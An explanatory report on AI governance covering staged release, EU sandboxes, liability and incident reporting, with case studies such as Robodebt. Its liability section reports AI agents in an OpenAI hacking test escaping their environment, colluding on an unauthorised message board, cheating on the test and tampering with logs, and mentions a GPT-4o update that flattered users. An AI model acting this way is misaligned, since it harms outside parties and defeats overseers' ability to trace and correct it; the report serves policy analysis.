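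An investigator with access to hiring records could study employers that use the same tool inside and outside New York City. If impact ratios improved in the city after July 2023 but not elsewhere, the law would be a plausible cause. The investigator would have to include employers that posted no audit, because some may have responded to the law by dropping the tool. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such tools for its New York jobs but still used them for other positions.

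## The case for staged release with checks at each step

An impact assessment written before launch can only predict what a system will do to people. Supporters of staged release think no single moment is right for assessing an AI system, because the best evidence comes from use, but by the time a system is in full use, it may already have hurt many people. They would release it to a small group first, study the results, and widen access only as the evidence improves. This would ease Collingridge's dilemma, provided the harms show up while few people depend on the system.

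Earnest could have introduced its scorecard in stages in 2015. It could have scored the first 500 applicants, had underwriters review every refusal, compared approval rates by group, and opened the product to everyone only if the gap was small. For these checks to do more than slow the launch, someone would have had to set the largest acceptable gap beforehand, and someone would have needed the power to stop the expansion.

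### Three kinds of rule for a lender

Gillis and colleagues' model of a lender and its regulator is the nearest thing to a formal argument for staged release, although it has only one launch. The lender builds its lending policy from past data, called the training signal, which hints at the conditions the policy will meet. The actual conditions, called the deployment state, include who applies and how the economy fares, and emerge only after launch. The lender wants profit, while the regulator also cares about borrowers who can't repay.

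The regulator writes a rule on inputs before the data exist, so the rule has to be the same whatever the data later show. A rule on the trained model can depend on the data, for example by allowing generous lending when the data are promising and forbidding it when they are not. The regulator can also write it to match any input rule, regardless of the data, so if checking is free, it can never do worse. A rule on outcomes is noisier, because it also penalises bad luck. If the penalty is mild, lenders may take too many risks, and if it is severe, they may turn away borrowers the regulator wants them to serve.

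In the paper's example, the lender chooses between a generous policy and a cautious one. A third policy, which makes needless errors, is worse for both sides. The example includes figures for how much each side gains.

| Policy | Lender, good times | Lender, bad times | Regulator, good times | Regulator, bad times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous | 6 | 2 | 5 | −1 |
| Cautious | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

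One time in four, the past data show that bad times are certain. Otherwise the data are promising, and good times follow with probability two thirds. The lender always expects to earn more from the generous policy. The regulator also prefers that policy when the data are promising, since it is then worth 3 on average and the cautious policy 2, but prefers the cautious policy when bad times are certain.

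| Rule | What the lender does | Regulator's average | Lender's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | Always generous | 2 | 4 |
| Ban on the generous policy | Always cautious | 2 | 2.5 |
| Heavy penalty after a bad outcome | Always cautious | 2 | 2.5 |
| Check before launch, at cost c | Generous only when the data are promising | 2.75 − c | 3.75 |
| Check only after a bad outcome | Generous only when the data are promising | 2.75 − c/4 | 3.75 |

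The heavy penalty reduces the lender's profit to −6 when generous lending coincides with bad times. Even with promising data, the generous policy then earns only 2 on average, against 3 for the cautious one, so the lender chooses the cautious policy. Checking the model before launch avoids this, but is worthwhile only if it costs less than 0.75. If it costs more, the regulator would do better to leave the lender alone.

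Gillis and colleagues concede that a milder penalty also works here. If a bad outcome merely wipes out the lender's profit, the lender behaves exactly as the regulator wishes and nobody has to inspect the model. But this depends on the data being so clear. Suppose good times still follow the discouraging data 40% of the time. Under the mild penalty, the lender then expects 2.4 from the generous policy and 2.2 from the cautious one, so it chooses the generous policy, although the regulator values that policy at 1.4 and the cautious one at 2. A heavier penalty would stop it, but a lender with few assets couldn't pay one. Judging by outcomes alone is therefore most reasonable where the test data closely resemble real use and the company can afford the penalty for a bad outcome.

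### Checking earlier conduct only after a bad outcome

The last row of the table shows conditional scrutiny, in which the regulator checks what the lender did before launch only after a bad outcome. In the example, the regulator checks whether the lender used the generous policy even though its data showed that bad times were coming. A lender that did this would certainly be checked and would end up with −6, whereas caution would have earned it 1, so it lends generously only when the data are promising. Bad times still follow in a third of those cases, so the regulator has to check one time in four. The arrangement is worthwhile if a check costs less than 3.

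With a penalty this heavy, even a check that catches just over one violation in eight will deter the lender. If the lender can lose only its profit, the check has to catch more than half. Either way, the check is possible only if the lender has kept the model and the data as they were at launch.

If the threat of scrutiny works, every check finds a lender that behaved properly. A regulator short of money would then be tempted to stop checking, and lenders would eventually notice. Conditional scrutiny also comes too late for the first victims, so although it is a sensible way to police thousands of lending models, it is poorly suited to a model that could help someone build a weapon.

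### What a pilot would add

Adding a stage to the example shows the value of staged release. Suppose that, when the data are promising, the lender first makes only a tenth of its loans under the generous policy and then finds out whether times are good. If times are bad, the regulator orders the cautious policy for the rest. The regulator's average rises from 2.75 to about 3.4, before the cost of supervision, because when promising data are followed by bad times, only a tenth of the loans are made under the generous policy instead of all of them.

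The gain from staged release depends on the results arriving in time. A pilot quickly shows which applicants a model refuses, but defaults on student loans can take years to appear. The gain also depends on who decides whether to continue. In bad times the lender still earns 2 from generous lending and only 1 from caution, so it would want to continue generous lending even after a pilot that went badly. The cautious policy produces the same outcome in good times and bad, so some borrowers have to take the risky loans before anyone can find out which times they are in.

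### Sandboxes and real-world tests in the EU

One of the EU AI Act's two arrangements for trying out a system before it goes on sale is the regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which the provider and a national authority agree on a plan for developing and testing the system for a limited time. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, which gives the amended text, the provider must reduce any significant risk that comes to light. If it can't, the authority may suspend the test or end the provider's participation. The provider stays liable for damage to others, but the authority won't fine it for breaking the Act as long as it follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith. This protection from fines gives a company a reason to be open about problems, which a duty to publish an assessment may not.

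At the end, the authority writes an exit report, which other officials must take "positively into account" when they assess the system. The public sees the report only if both the authority and the provider agree. The Act lets each plan set the results the test should produce, and doesn't require a good report before the system can be sold. A company whose credit model did badly could leave and later sign its own declaration of conformity, although the authority would already know which problems to check for.

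Taking part in a sandbox is voluntary, and few companies have had the chance. Marcelin (2026), in *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, cites a count from August 2025 in which only Spain had a sandbox running, with 12 high-risk systems in it, and 16 countries had not announced any plans. The amended Act gives member states until August 2027 to set one up, a year longer than before. Marcelin also warns that companies may pick the country with the most lenient sandbox. On 4 December 2026, member states agreed on common principles for sandboxes in all industries, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026), but these are a recommendation.

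The other arrangement is a test on real people outside a sandbox, under a plan the authority must approve. The version of the rules in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 60*, which predates this year's amendments, limits a test to six months. The provider can extend it by another six if it notifies the authority and explains why. People must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. Inspectors may arrive unannounced, and after a serious incident the provider must fix the problem at once or suspend the test until it has. The amendments extended such tests to AI in some regulated products, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60* shows.

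The authority therefore controls entry to the test, but the provider decides what to do with the results. The provider must report the final outcome, but Article 60 does not require the system to achieve a particular result before the provider can sell it.

### Limited release of frontier models

Anthropic's Mythos was the most prominent staged release of 2026. Anthropic first gave the model to a small group so that its members could strengthen their defences. The group included Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and the bank JPMorganChase, according to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws in software, and that the company was adding roughly 150 organisations from over 15 countries. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

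Anthropic decided when to move to the next stage. In its 2 June announcement, it made general release depend on "highly robust safeguards" against misuse, which neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built. It did not specify a test that the safeguards would have to pass. Anthropic described checking and patching the flaws as the bottleneck, so it could have set a measurable condition by promising to wait until partners had patched a certain share of the most serious ones.

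Waiting has a drawback here that it doesn't have in the lending example. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. A restricted stage therefore gives defenders a limited head start, which one developer can't extend by delaying its own wider release.

### Reports from the people affected

Companies and authorities can miss harms they don't think to measure. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, propose that anyone affected by a particular system should be able to report a bad experience with it. An organisation would combine the reports over time and act when a pattern emerged. The American system for reporting vaccine side effects already works like this. Analysts used its reports to establish that heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination was mainly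 a risk for younger men. Knowing which group is at risk lets a regulator restrict use for that group instead of stopping it for everybody.

For a lending model, a non-profit might collect complaints from refused applicants along with their race and sex. It could then run a statistical test that is updated with each new complaint and designed to keep false alarms rare. The test has to allow for some groups complaining more readily than others. Suppose a group makes up 20% of applicants and its members are at most one and a half times as likely as others to report the same treatment. If the model harmed everyone equally, the group would file no more than about 27% of the complaints. A share of 40%, sustained over many complaints, would justify an investigation.

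What happens next depends on who runs the scheme. A developer can withdraw an update, and a hospital can restrict how its doctors use a program, but an outside group can only apply pressure or help bring a lawsuit. Dai and colleagues know of no public scheme of this kind in mainstream use for AI. They also warn that people may try to manipulate the results or may never hear that they can report, and that outside groups often run out of money.

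Reports of harm are better suited to stopping an expansion than to justifying one, because a company that could widen a system's use whenever complaints were few would have a reason to make complaining difficult.

### Who bears the risk of the early stages

Critics can object that staged release turns the first users into test subjects. EU law partly addresses this by requiring consent. *Article 61* (Mishcon de Reya) requires that people receive clear information about a real-world test and freely agree before they take part. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason and have their data deleted. The police may skip consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but the test must then have no negative effect on the people involved.

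Consent protects people less when they badly need a loan, and reversing a refusal after three months doesn't bring back a house that someone else has bought. Volunteers may also differ from ordinary applicants, which makes the test less informative. Still, a full launch would expose the same people to the same risk, along with everybody else, usually without their consent. The objection is strongest when a company uses a pilot to find faults it could have found by testing on old data or by randomly assigning applicants to the old and new models while a person makes the real decision.

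With frontier models, the people at risk are often not the users. A hospital hit by a cyberattack, for example, never agreed to a trial of the model the attacker used. Small stages also miss rare harms. If a harm affects one person in 10,000, a pilot with 1,000 people has only about a 10% chance of including a case, so monitoring has to continue after the last stage.

### Whether anyone will stop a popular product

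The other objection is that stages become formalities once customers want the product. Anthropic released Fable 5, a model in the same class as Mythos, to the public on 9 June, a week after writing that the necessary safeguards did not yet exist. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that less than three months earlier the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Fable 5 came with protections against hacking and dangerous biological questions, and Anthropic may have finished them sooner than it expected. But the company had set no measurable condition for release, so outsiders could not tell whether the model had met its standard or the company had lowered it.

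Companies can reverse a release. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, about a week after users began complaining that it flattered them, endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medicine. Dai and colleagues' account suggests that this was an easy case because the fault was obvious, the complaints spread widely on social media, and OpenAI could return to the previous version. Anthropic shut down Fable 5 only after the government imposed export controls. A lender whose new model wrongly rejected applicants without anyone noticing would face neither public nor government pressure to withdraw it.

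The best protection is probably to write down the conditions for each stage before it begins, and to stop by default unless someone shows that the system has met them. American regulators do something similar for medical software with predetermined change control plans, which specify in advance what a maker may change.

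## Whether harm is noticed and paid for after deployment

Liability makes companies careful only if somebody notices the harm, traces it to a company and gets the company to pay. In the worked example based on Shavell's model, liability did better than a uniform safety standard only if victims sued after more than about 69% of accidents. If noticing, tracing and payment are equally likely to succeed, each has to succeed about 88% of the time to reach 69% overall. If each succeeds half the time, the company pays for one harm in eight.

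### Who finds the harm

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, studied 480 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of mostly news reports about AI failures. They left out scams and other deliberate misuse. Internal monitoring detected 24 of the incidents, or 5%. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and lawsuits revealed the other 456.

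Companies may find more than 5% of the harm they do, because a fault that a company finds and repairs quietly seldom gets into the news. Suppose companies find 80 of every 100 faults and outsiders find the other 20. If 1 of the companies' 80 and 19 of the outsiders' 20 become public, the database will show that companies found 5%. The figure is better evidence of how the public learns about harm, which matters for liability because victims can hardly sue over a fault that the company repaired without telling them.

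Mumtaz and colleagues also report that 77% of the incidents showed no evidence of the post-market monitoring that the EU's AI Act requires. This figure is weak evidence of neglect. A program searched the incident reports for keywords, so even if a company monitored its system, its incident was counted as showing no evidence unless a journalist mentioned the monitoring. The monitoring duty for stand-alone high-risk systems doesn't apply until December 2027, and many of the incidents happened outside Europe. The researchers also found far better compliance where companies had detected the incident themselves, but their test for compliance partly depended on how the incident was detected, which explains some of the difference.

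Publicity seems to have an effect. By the same keyword method, 57.5% of the incidents led to a recall, suspension or removal, usually under outside pressure.

But companies seldom explain what went wrong. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined 962 incidents from the same database. The database's editors had tagged reports on 48 of them as responses from the organisations responsible, but only five of those reports were official statements the organisations had volunteered. Most of the others described what victims or legislators did, or quoted a spokesperson answering a journalist.

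A response was no more likely when it was clear whom to blame because a single organisation had both built and used the system. Such cases made up 45% of all incidents, but only 33% of those with a response. In a handful of cases, it seemed to matter more who the victim was. Microsoft published a blog post after its chatbot Tay posted racist messages, but opened an investigation within a month when another of its products harmed an organisation.

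### What incident databases miss

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) lists six conditions a harm must meet to enter a public database. Someone has to be able to detect the harm and recognise AI as the cause. A record has to exist, and it has to reach someone who reports it. The database has to pick up the report, and the harm has to fit its definition of an incident. If half of the remaining harms met each condition, one in 64 would enter the database.

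Some kinds of harm are much more likely to be reported than others. A fatal crash or a shocking chatbot answer in English usually gets reported. Mengesha and colleagues describe a harm that usually doesn't, in which a credit model in a non-English-speaking country penalises people from certain postcodes. No applicant can afford to pursue it, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern. The AI Incident Database also depends heavily on a few people. By mid-2026, 123 named contributors had sent in 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions.

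A rising number of incidents can also give the wrong idea of how dangerous a system is. Mengesha and colleagues looked for conversations in which an American user sought support and a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The researchers then estimated the true numbers, mainly from figures OpenAI had published about its own users.

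| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the database | 2 | 12 |
| Estimated conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% |

The number of entries rose sixfold while the share of bad responses fell by almost half. The estimates are rough because they assume that other chatbots and their users resemble OpenAI's. Also, a bad response does not always lead to an injury. But even if the estimates are ten times too high, the database contains only a tiny fraction of the bad responses.

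New reporting laws will fill few of these gaps. California's law covers only the most serious incidents at a few frontier developers, and the EU's definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms. Neither law requires the authorities to publish the reports, according to Mengesha and colleagues, so a victim may never learn that others have had the same experience.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

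The best-known case of slow detection comes from the Netherlands. In 2013 the Dutch tax office began to use a program that scored applications for childcare benefits by their risk of error or fraud. One factor was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials checked the highest-scoring applications but could not see why a score was high. If they found a mistake, even a missing signature, the office could stop the benefit and demand back everything it had paid, often tens of thousands of euros.

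Parents and a lawyer for some of them were protesting by 2014. In early 2017 one of the tax office's legal advisers warned that it had acted unlawfully towards a group of parents and should compensate them, but her superiors did not follow her advice. That August the National Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, publicly recommended compensation for more than 200 families. Journalists exposed the wider pattern in 2018 and 2019. A parliamentary inquiry called the parents' treatment an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month.

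Tens of thousands of families had suffered, and some had lost their homes. About seven years after the program was introduced, the government promised each wronged parent at least €30,000. It had first expected the compensation to cost roughly €500 million, but by 2022 the estimate was over €5 billion. The data protection authority imposed a fine of €2.75 million for the unlawful use of nationality data.

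Many parents went to court, but until October 2019 the highest administrative court upheld the rule that a small mistake could cost a family the whole benefit. The parents knew who had taken their money, but they did not know that a program had helped to select them. Nobody can say exactly how many families the program harmed, because officials also chose some families by hand, for example for using a childminding agency suspected of fraud, and because the harshest demands came from the law and the way the office read it.

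The affair is therefore good evidence of how long a harmful system can run when each victim sees only one case, though it is weak evidence about the program's accuracy. Even compensation on this scale gave tax officials little reason to be careful, because taxpayers bear the cost and it fell due years after the officials had made their decisions. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which wrongly demanded welfare repayments, also ran for years before the government repaid people.

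### Proving who caused the harm

A victim who notices the harm usually has to prove that the company did something wrong and that this caused the loss. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) argues that AI makes both hard to prove, because outsiders can't see how a system reached its result, its behaviour may change, and several companies may have contributed to it. The company also has most of the evidence.

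Some of the difficulty would remain even if the company disclosed everything. Suppose a faulty model refuses 30 of 100 loan applicants from some group, and a sound model would have refused 20. Ten people were refused because of the fault, but if nothing distinguishes them from the other 20, each refused applicant has a one-in-three chance of being one of the ten. If each applicant had to prove that the fault more likely than not caused their refusal, all 30 would lose their cases and the lender would pay nothing. A regulator, or a court willing to judge the group as a whole, could still act on the ten extra refusals.

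When several companies are involved, each can blame another. Richards and colleagues describe a program for predicting sepsis that made many more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised. The developer's spokesperson pointed out that hospitals could adjust the program. Responsibility is also harder to assign across borders. In Tran's example, a company in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on an American model. A patient who gets dangerous advice may have a fairly clear claim against the local company, but the American developer's responsibility is unsettled.

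With generative AI, the victim often has no relationship with any of the companies. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) analysed 499 incidents in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* and found that most harmed people who had not used the system. In 198 incidents, somebody had used the system maliciously, often to make a deepfake (a fabricated image or recording of a real person). Victims who never used the system have no contract to rely on and can't protect themselves by choosing a safer product.

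The person who made a deepfake may also be impossible to find. In 9.4% of the incidents that Richards and colleagues studied, nobody knew who had built the system or who had used it, and 80% of those cases involved deepfakes. Outrage over such cases has led legislators to propose new laws, but a victim can't collect damages from an unknown person. A victim who sued the developer would have to persuade a court that the developer should pay for a crime someone else committed.

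Lawsuits have worked better against the police. After three false arrests involving face recognition and one successful lawsuit, the Detroit police tightened their rules for using it. People who are wrongly arrested know that they were harmed and who did it, and courts have long experience with such cases.

### Europe's new liability rules

The EU has made some of these claims easier to prove. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It keeps the strict liability for defective products that the EU introduced in 1985, and now states expressly that software, including AI, is a product. Manufacturers can also be liable for defects caused by their later updates or by what the system learns in use.

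The claimant still has to prove a defect, a loss and that the defect caused the loss. If the claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that the defect or the causal link is likely, and the company then has to disprove it.

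The presumption about safety rules shows how requirements set before deployment can support liability. A provider that skipped a test the AI Act requires would be easier to sue. But claimants will get little help from the Act's high-risk requirements until those start to apply.

Under the directive, people can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of personal data files. They can't claim for discrimination, invasion of privacy or purely financial loss, and companies can't claim at all. Someone harmed by a chatbot's medical advice might have a case, but an applicant wrongly refused by a European version of Earnest's scorecard would not. A manufacturer can also escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence could matter a great deal for AI, where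 many harms are hard to predict, though member states may remove it.

Another proposed law, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped with some of the claims this one leaves out. The European Commission proposed it in September 2022 for cases where the victim must prove fault. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and in some cases would have presumed that a company's fault caused the system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement.

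A refused applicant in Europe must therefore rely on national law, data protection law and discrimination law. Under EU discrimination law, a company has to justify itself once the claimant presents facts that suggest discrimination, but a single refused applicant seldom has such facts.

### The Hugging Face break-in and California's lawsuit

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI had not released the models, but the break-in counts as deployment because it affected people outside the company. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, which study AI risks. About 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, used an unauthorised message board between 7 and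 13 July. They worked together for days to cheat on the test and tried to tamper with logs, which investigators need to trace such an attack.

Hugging Face noticed and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to OpenAI's own tests, according to the San Francisco broadcaster KQED. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July and has confirmed its part in it. Hugging Face is a technology company able to spot an attack on its own servers, but a small charity might not have noticed one. Even after OpenAI admitted responsibility, outsiders needed its help to work out what had happened. Three investigators spent a total of six days at its offices, according to the opening of their report, which beSpacific (2026) reposted.

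California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was foreseeable, because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in earlier weeks that agents had escaped. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit appears to single it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. In early December the case had just begun, and no court had decided whether the allegations were true.

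The suit supports part of the argument for free release, because California could bring it without a new AI law, under general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances (activities that endanger the community). Bonta wants the court to penalize OpenAI, take away its profits from the conduct and order it to change its practices. But Hugging Face would have to bring its own claim to recover damages. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would also work much like a safety regulation, except that a judge would write it for one company after an accident.

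The complaint also shows how much a company can withhold. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but according to the state it has refused to give detailed information about all of these incidents. The state says its subpoenas (legal orders to hand over evidence) produced little beyond public material and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI may dispute this account, but if the account is accurate, a victim without a state's legal powers would find out even less.

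Pennsylvania also belongs to a coalition of 15 states demanding more information from OpenAI about the break-in, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Florida has sued the company over the safety of ChatGPT, and WNYC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses* counts more than 20 lawsuits over harms allegedly linked to OpenAI. People and governments do sue AI companies when the harm is dramatic and they know which company to sue.

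### Where liability can work

The prospects for liability therefore differ greatly between harms. The table gives a rough judgement for five of them.

| Harm | Do victims notice? | Can they trace it? | Can they get paid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash of a self-driving car | Yes | Usually, from the car's records | Usually, through insurance or product liability |
| Wrongful arrest after a face match | Yes | Often, if the police disclose the match | Often |
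| Deepfake scam | Often, but late | Rarely to the scammer | Rarely |
| Unfair loan refusal | They see the refusal but not the pattern | Rarely without data on other applicants | Rarely, unless an authority acts |
| Catastrophe caused by a frontier model | Yes | Perhaps, with the developer's records | Only up to what the developer owns or its insurance covers |

Liability is a reasonable main safeguard for the crash and the arrest, although compensation can't undo a death. For loan refusals, it has to be backed by an authority that can inspect lenders' records, as Massachusetts did with Earnest. For catastrophes, most of the loss would go unpaid even if the harm were always detected.

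These judgements would be firmer if anyone had measured how often harm leads to payment. A regulator could draw 2,000 refused loan applications at random from several lenders and have experienced underwriters decide them again without seeing the model's score. At least two underwriters should review each case, because they make mistakes too. If they found 100 wrongful refusals, the regulator could check how many of those applicants had complained, sued or received money. If only three had received money, liability would be far too weak to keep lenders careful.

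For harms that leave no such file, researchers could estimate the total number of incidents by comparing separate lists, a method used in epidemiology. Suppose one list has 100 incidents, another has 80, and 20 appear on both. The second list then contains a fifth of the incidents on the first. If the lists are independent, it also contains about a fifth of all incidents, so the total is about 400. Today's databases draw on much the same news, so they overlap too much and the estimate would be too low. Hospital records or complaints to consumer agencies would make a better second list.

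Companies would also have to disclose how often people use their systems, because without that figure nobody can tell whether a product with more reported harms is more dangerous or just more popular. Tran notes that some insurers are already testing policies for losses from chatbot errors, and their claims records will show how often companies pay and how much, including in cases that settle before a court hears them.

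## Whether harms can be foreseen

Assessment before deployment can only prevent harm that somebody foresees and acts on. When officials or engineers have warning of a harm and go ahead anyway, more assessment won't help unless an outsider can read the results or stop the launch. When nobody looks for the harm, as with the pneumonia model that recommended sending asthmatics home, a better assessment might be enough. When the harm comes from a use or reaction that nobody imagined, only a small first release and continued monitoring can limit the damage.

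### Robodebt and the advice that Cabinet never saw

In 2015 the Australian government adopted an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover welfare overpayments. The program took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year, and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight while on benefits. If the figures differed, the person had to disprove the debt or pay it.

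For example, someone earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, loses the job, and claims benefits for the second half, correctly reporting no income. The program divides A$26,000 by 26 fortnights and gets A$1,000 for each, so the person wrongly appears to have hidden A$13,000 of income while on benefits.

Officials knew before robodebt's launch that its use of averaging was probably unlawful. The Department of Human Services designed the scheme in 2014, according to LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings*, a legal magazine's account of the public inquiry that reported in 2023. That November, the Department of Social Services received legal advice that averaging "did not accord with legislation", and in early 2015 the department told Human Services that the law might have to change. On 20 February the social services minister, Scott Morrison, signed a document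 that mentioned this possible change. But the proposal that went to Cabinet left out both the legal problem and the plan to use averaging.

A later investigation found that a senior manager at Human Services had deliberately misled Social Services officials while preparing that proposal, according to Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in Robodebt rollout*.

The government began with a limited release, but by late 2016 it was sending out more than 20,000 letters a week. In March 2017 a tribunal found averaging unlawful, and the departments ignored the ruling. The Ombudsman investigated that year, but officials misled him, and the government then cited his findings to defend the scheme. The government did not stop relying on averaging alone until November 2019.

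By then Robodebt had unlawfully claimed A$1.76 billion from about 526,000 people, as Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said when the inquiry reported. According to the inquiry's figures, quoted in the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*, the scheme cost A$971 million and saved A$406 million, a net loss of A$565 million. The planned saving was A$4.7 billion, according to AAP's *Robodebt royal commission report to be handed down*. The inquiry heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after the scheme pursued them for debts.

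The warnings concerned the law, and there is less evidence that anyone predicted the suffering. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's banking regulator, APRA, quotes the head of the inquiry, Catherine Holmes, on "how little thought was given to how it would affect welfare recipients". Another internal study would probably have changed little, since Social Services already had the most important finding. Publishing the legal advice, or giving an outside authority the power to reject the scheme, might have stopped it. The inquiry recommended including the underlying legal advice in proposals to Cabinet and creating a body to audit automated decisions.

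### Methods for looking ahead

Several research groups have tried to make foresight more systematic. One approach, *AI Mismatches* (Saxena, Jung and colleagues, 2025), compares the performance a task needs with the performance a team can realistically expect from a planned system. Moderately accurate speech recognition is fine for transcribing a voicemail, since the recipient can guess the missing words, but not for a court transcript. A team that noticed such a gap could drop the idea before writing any code.

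To find out what produces these gaps, the researchers studied 774 AI applications. Of these, 261 were cases of harm, condensed from 478 by merging similar incidents, and the rest were mostly industry case studies. The researchers left out deliberate misuse, such as deepfake pornography. Over a year of weekly meetings, they grouped the causes into factors, such as poor data, and arranged these factors in seven charts that mark risky combinations. Trying the charts on six case studies showed that they can describe failures, but the researchers derived the factors from cases whose outcomes they already knew.

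Ordinary people can also help to anticipate harm. In *ECHO* (Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali, 2025), 251 students, most from technical subjects, read short scenarios about a biased system for diagnosing disease or hiring staff. The 40 scenarios combined these two fields with five sources of bias and four points of view, such as a patient's or a developer's. After an hour's lecture on bias and harm, each student read two scenarios and picked up to two harms for each from a list. ChatGPT answered the same questions, and the researchers pooled its answers with the students'.

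The students' answers mostly made sense. When the hiring system's makers had tested it on unrepresentative data, 72% of the answers said that applicants would lose opportunities. When the diagnostic model was too crude, 80% said that patients' health would suffer. But the source of the bias clearly affected the answers in only one of the eight combinations of field and viewpoint. In four others, the effect passed only a lenient statistical test. A few students chose violence as a harm where the scenario contained none.

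The scenarios also told the students what was wrong with the system. In Earnest's case, the hard part was noticing that the college default rate could stand in for race. Once someone notices that, it is easy to see who will pay more. Tantalaki and colleagues describe their results as perceptions and did not compare them with harm that real systems had caused.

Past incidents may help people notice flaws in a planned product. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) presents a program that takes a description of the product and returns the five most relevant of 2,034 recorded incidents. The program compares the product with each incident on eight features, such as the type of technology and the intended users, and on the wording of their descriptions. It learned how much weight to give each feature from GPT-4o's ratings of 50,000 pairs of products and incidents. The language model rated each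 pair from 1 to 5 on six questions, such as whether the incident fitted the product's field, and the researchers averaged the ratings.

A language model judged RiskLens's suggestions better than a generic program's in 86.2% of comparisons, and in 85.3% for products that appeared over the following twenty months. The researchers then watched 21 people use RiskLens and added 13 features that these users had missed, such as existing safeguards and vulnerable groups. The revised version won 91.4% of its comparisons.

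These figures measure whether a suggestion looks relevant, not whether the harm occurs. Tang and colleagues have some of the data for a harder test. They could take the 9,688 products they collected up to October 2024, freeze the program's suggestions as of that date, and check what went wrong with those products afterwards. Many of the products are probably too small for journalists to notice their failures, so the researchers would have to ask the users.

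### What companies had told their investors

Dated documents are better evidence of foresight than anyone's later judgement. American law requires listed companies to tell investors about important risks, including those from AI. In *Whose Risks Count?* (November 2026), Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues compared these disclosures with what later happened. They collected 9,001 incidents and 18,229 filings by 328 companies, and used language models to sort both into 24 types of risk. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had made the necessary filings both before and after the incident.

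In 852 of the 1,901 cases, or 45%, a company had disclosed that type of risk before the incident. In another 99 it did so only afterwards, and in 950 it never did. The rate of prior disclosure was 58% for companies that had supplied the system and 24% for those that had only used it. This gap is worrying for systems such as lending models, where the deployer decides whom the system affects.

The 45% is a poor measure of what companies foresaw, and it could be wrong in either direction. It may be too high because many of the warnings were vague. Microsoft's statement that "AI algorithms may be flawed" counted as a warning of the false answers its Bing chatbot later gave. In a check of 94 matches, one of the two coders found that 43 rested on similarly general statements. Companies also seem to follow trends in what they disclose. The share that disclosed any harm from AI rose from 13% at the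 end of 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, to 57% in the third quarter of 2026. Companies rarely added a type of risk after a similar incident of their own.

This figure may be too low because companies need not tell investors about harm that will cost them nothing. Companies had disclosed the risk beforehand for 62% of system failures, but for only 1% of harms to society such as disinformation. One harm to society came from a 2024 change to Google's search results, which cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. Google's parent company had not disclosed that type of risk, but its engineers may well have known that a change in ranking can ruin a news site.

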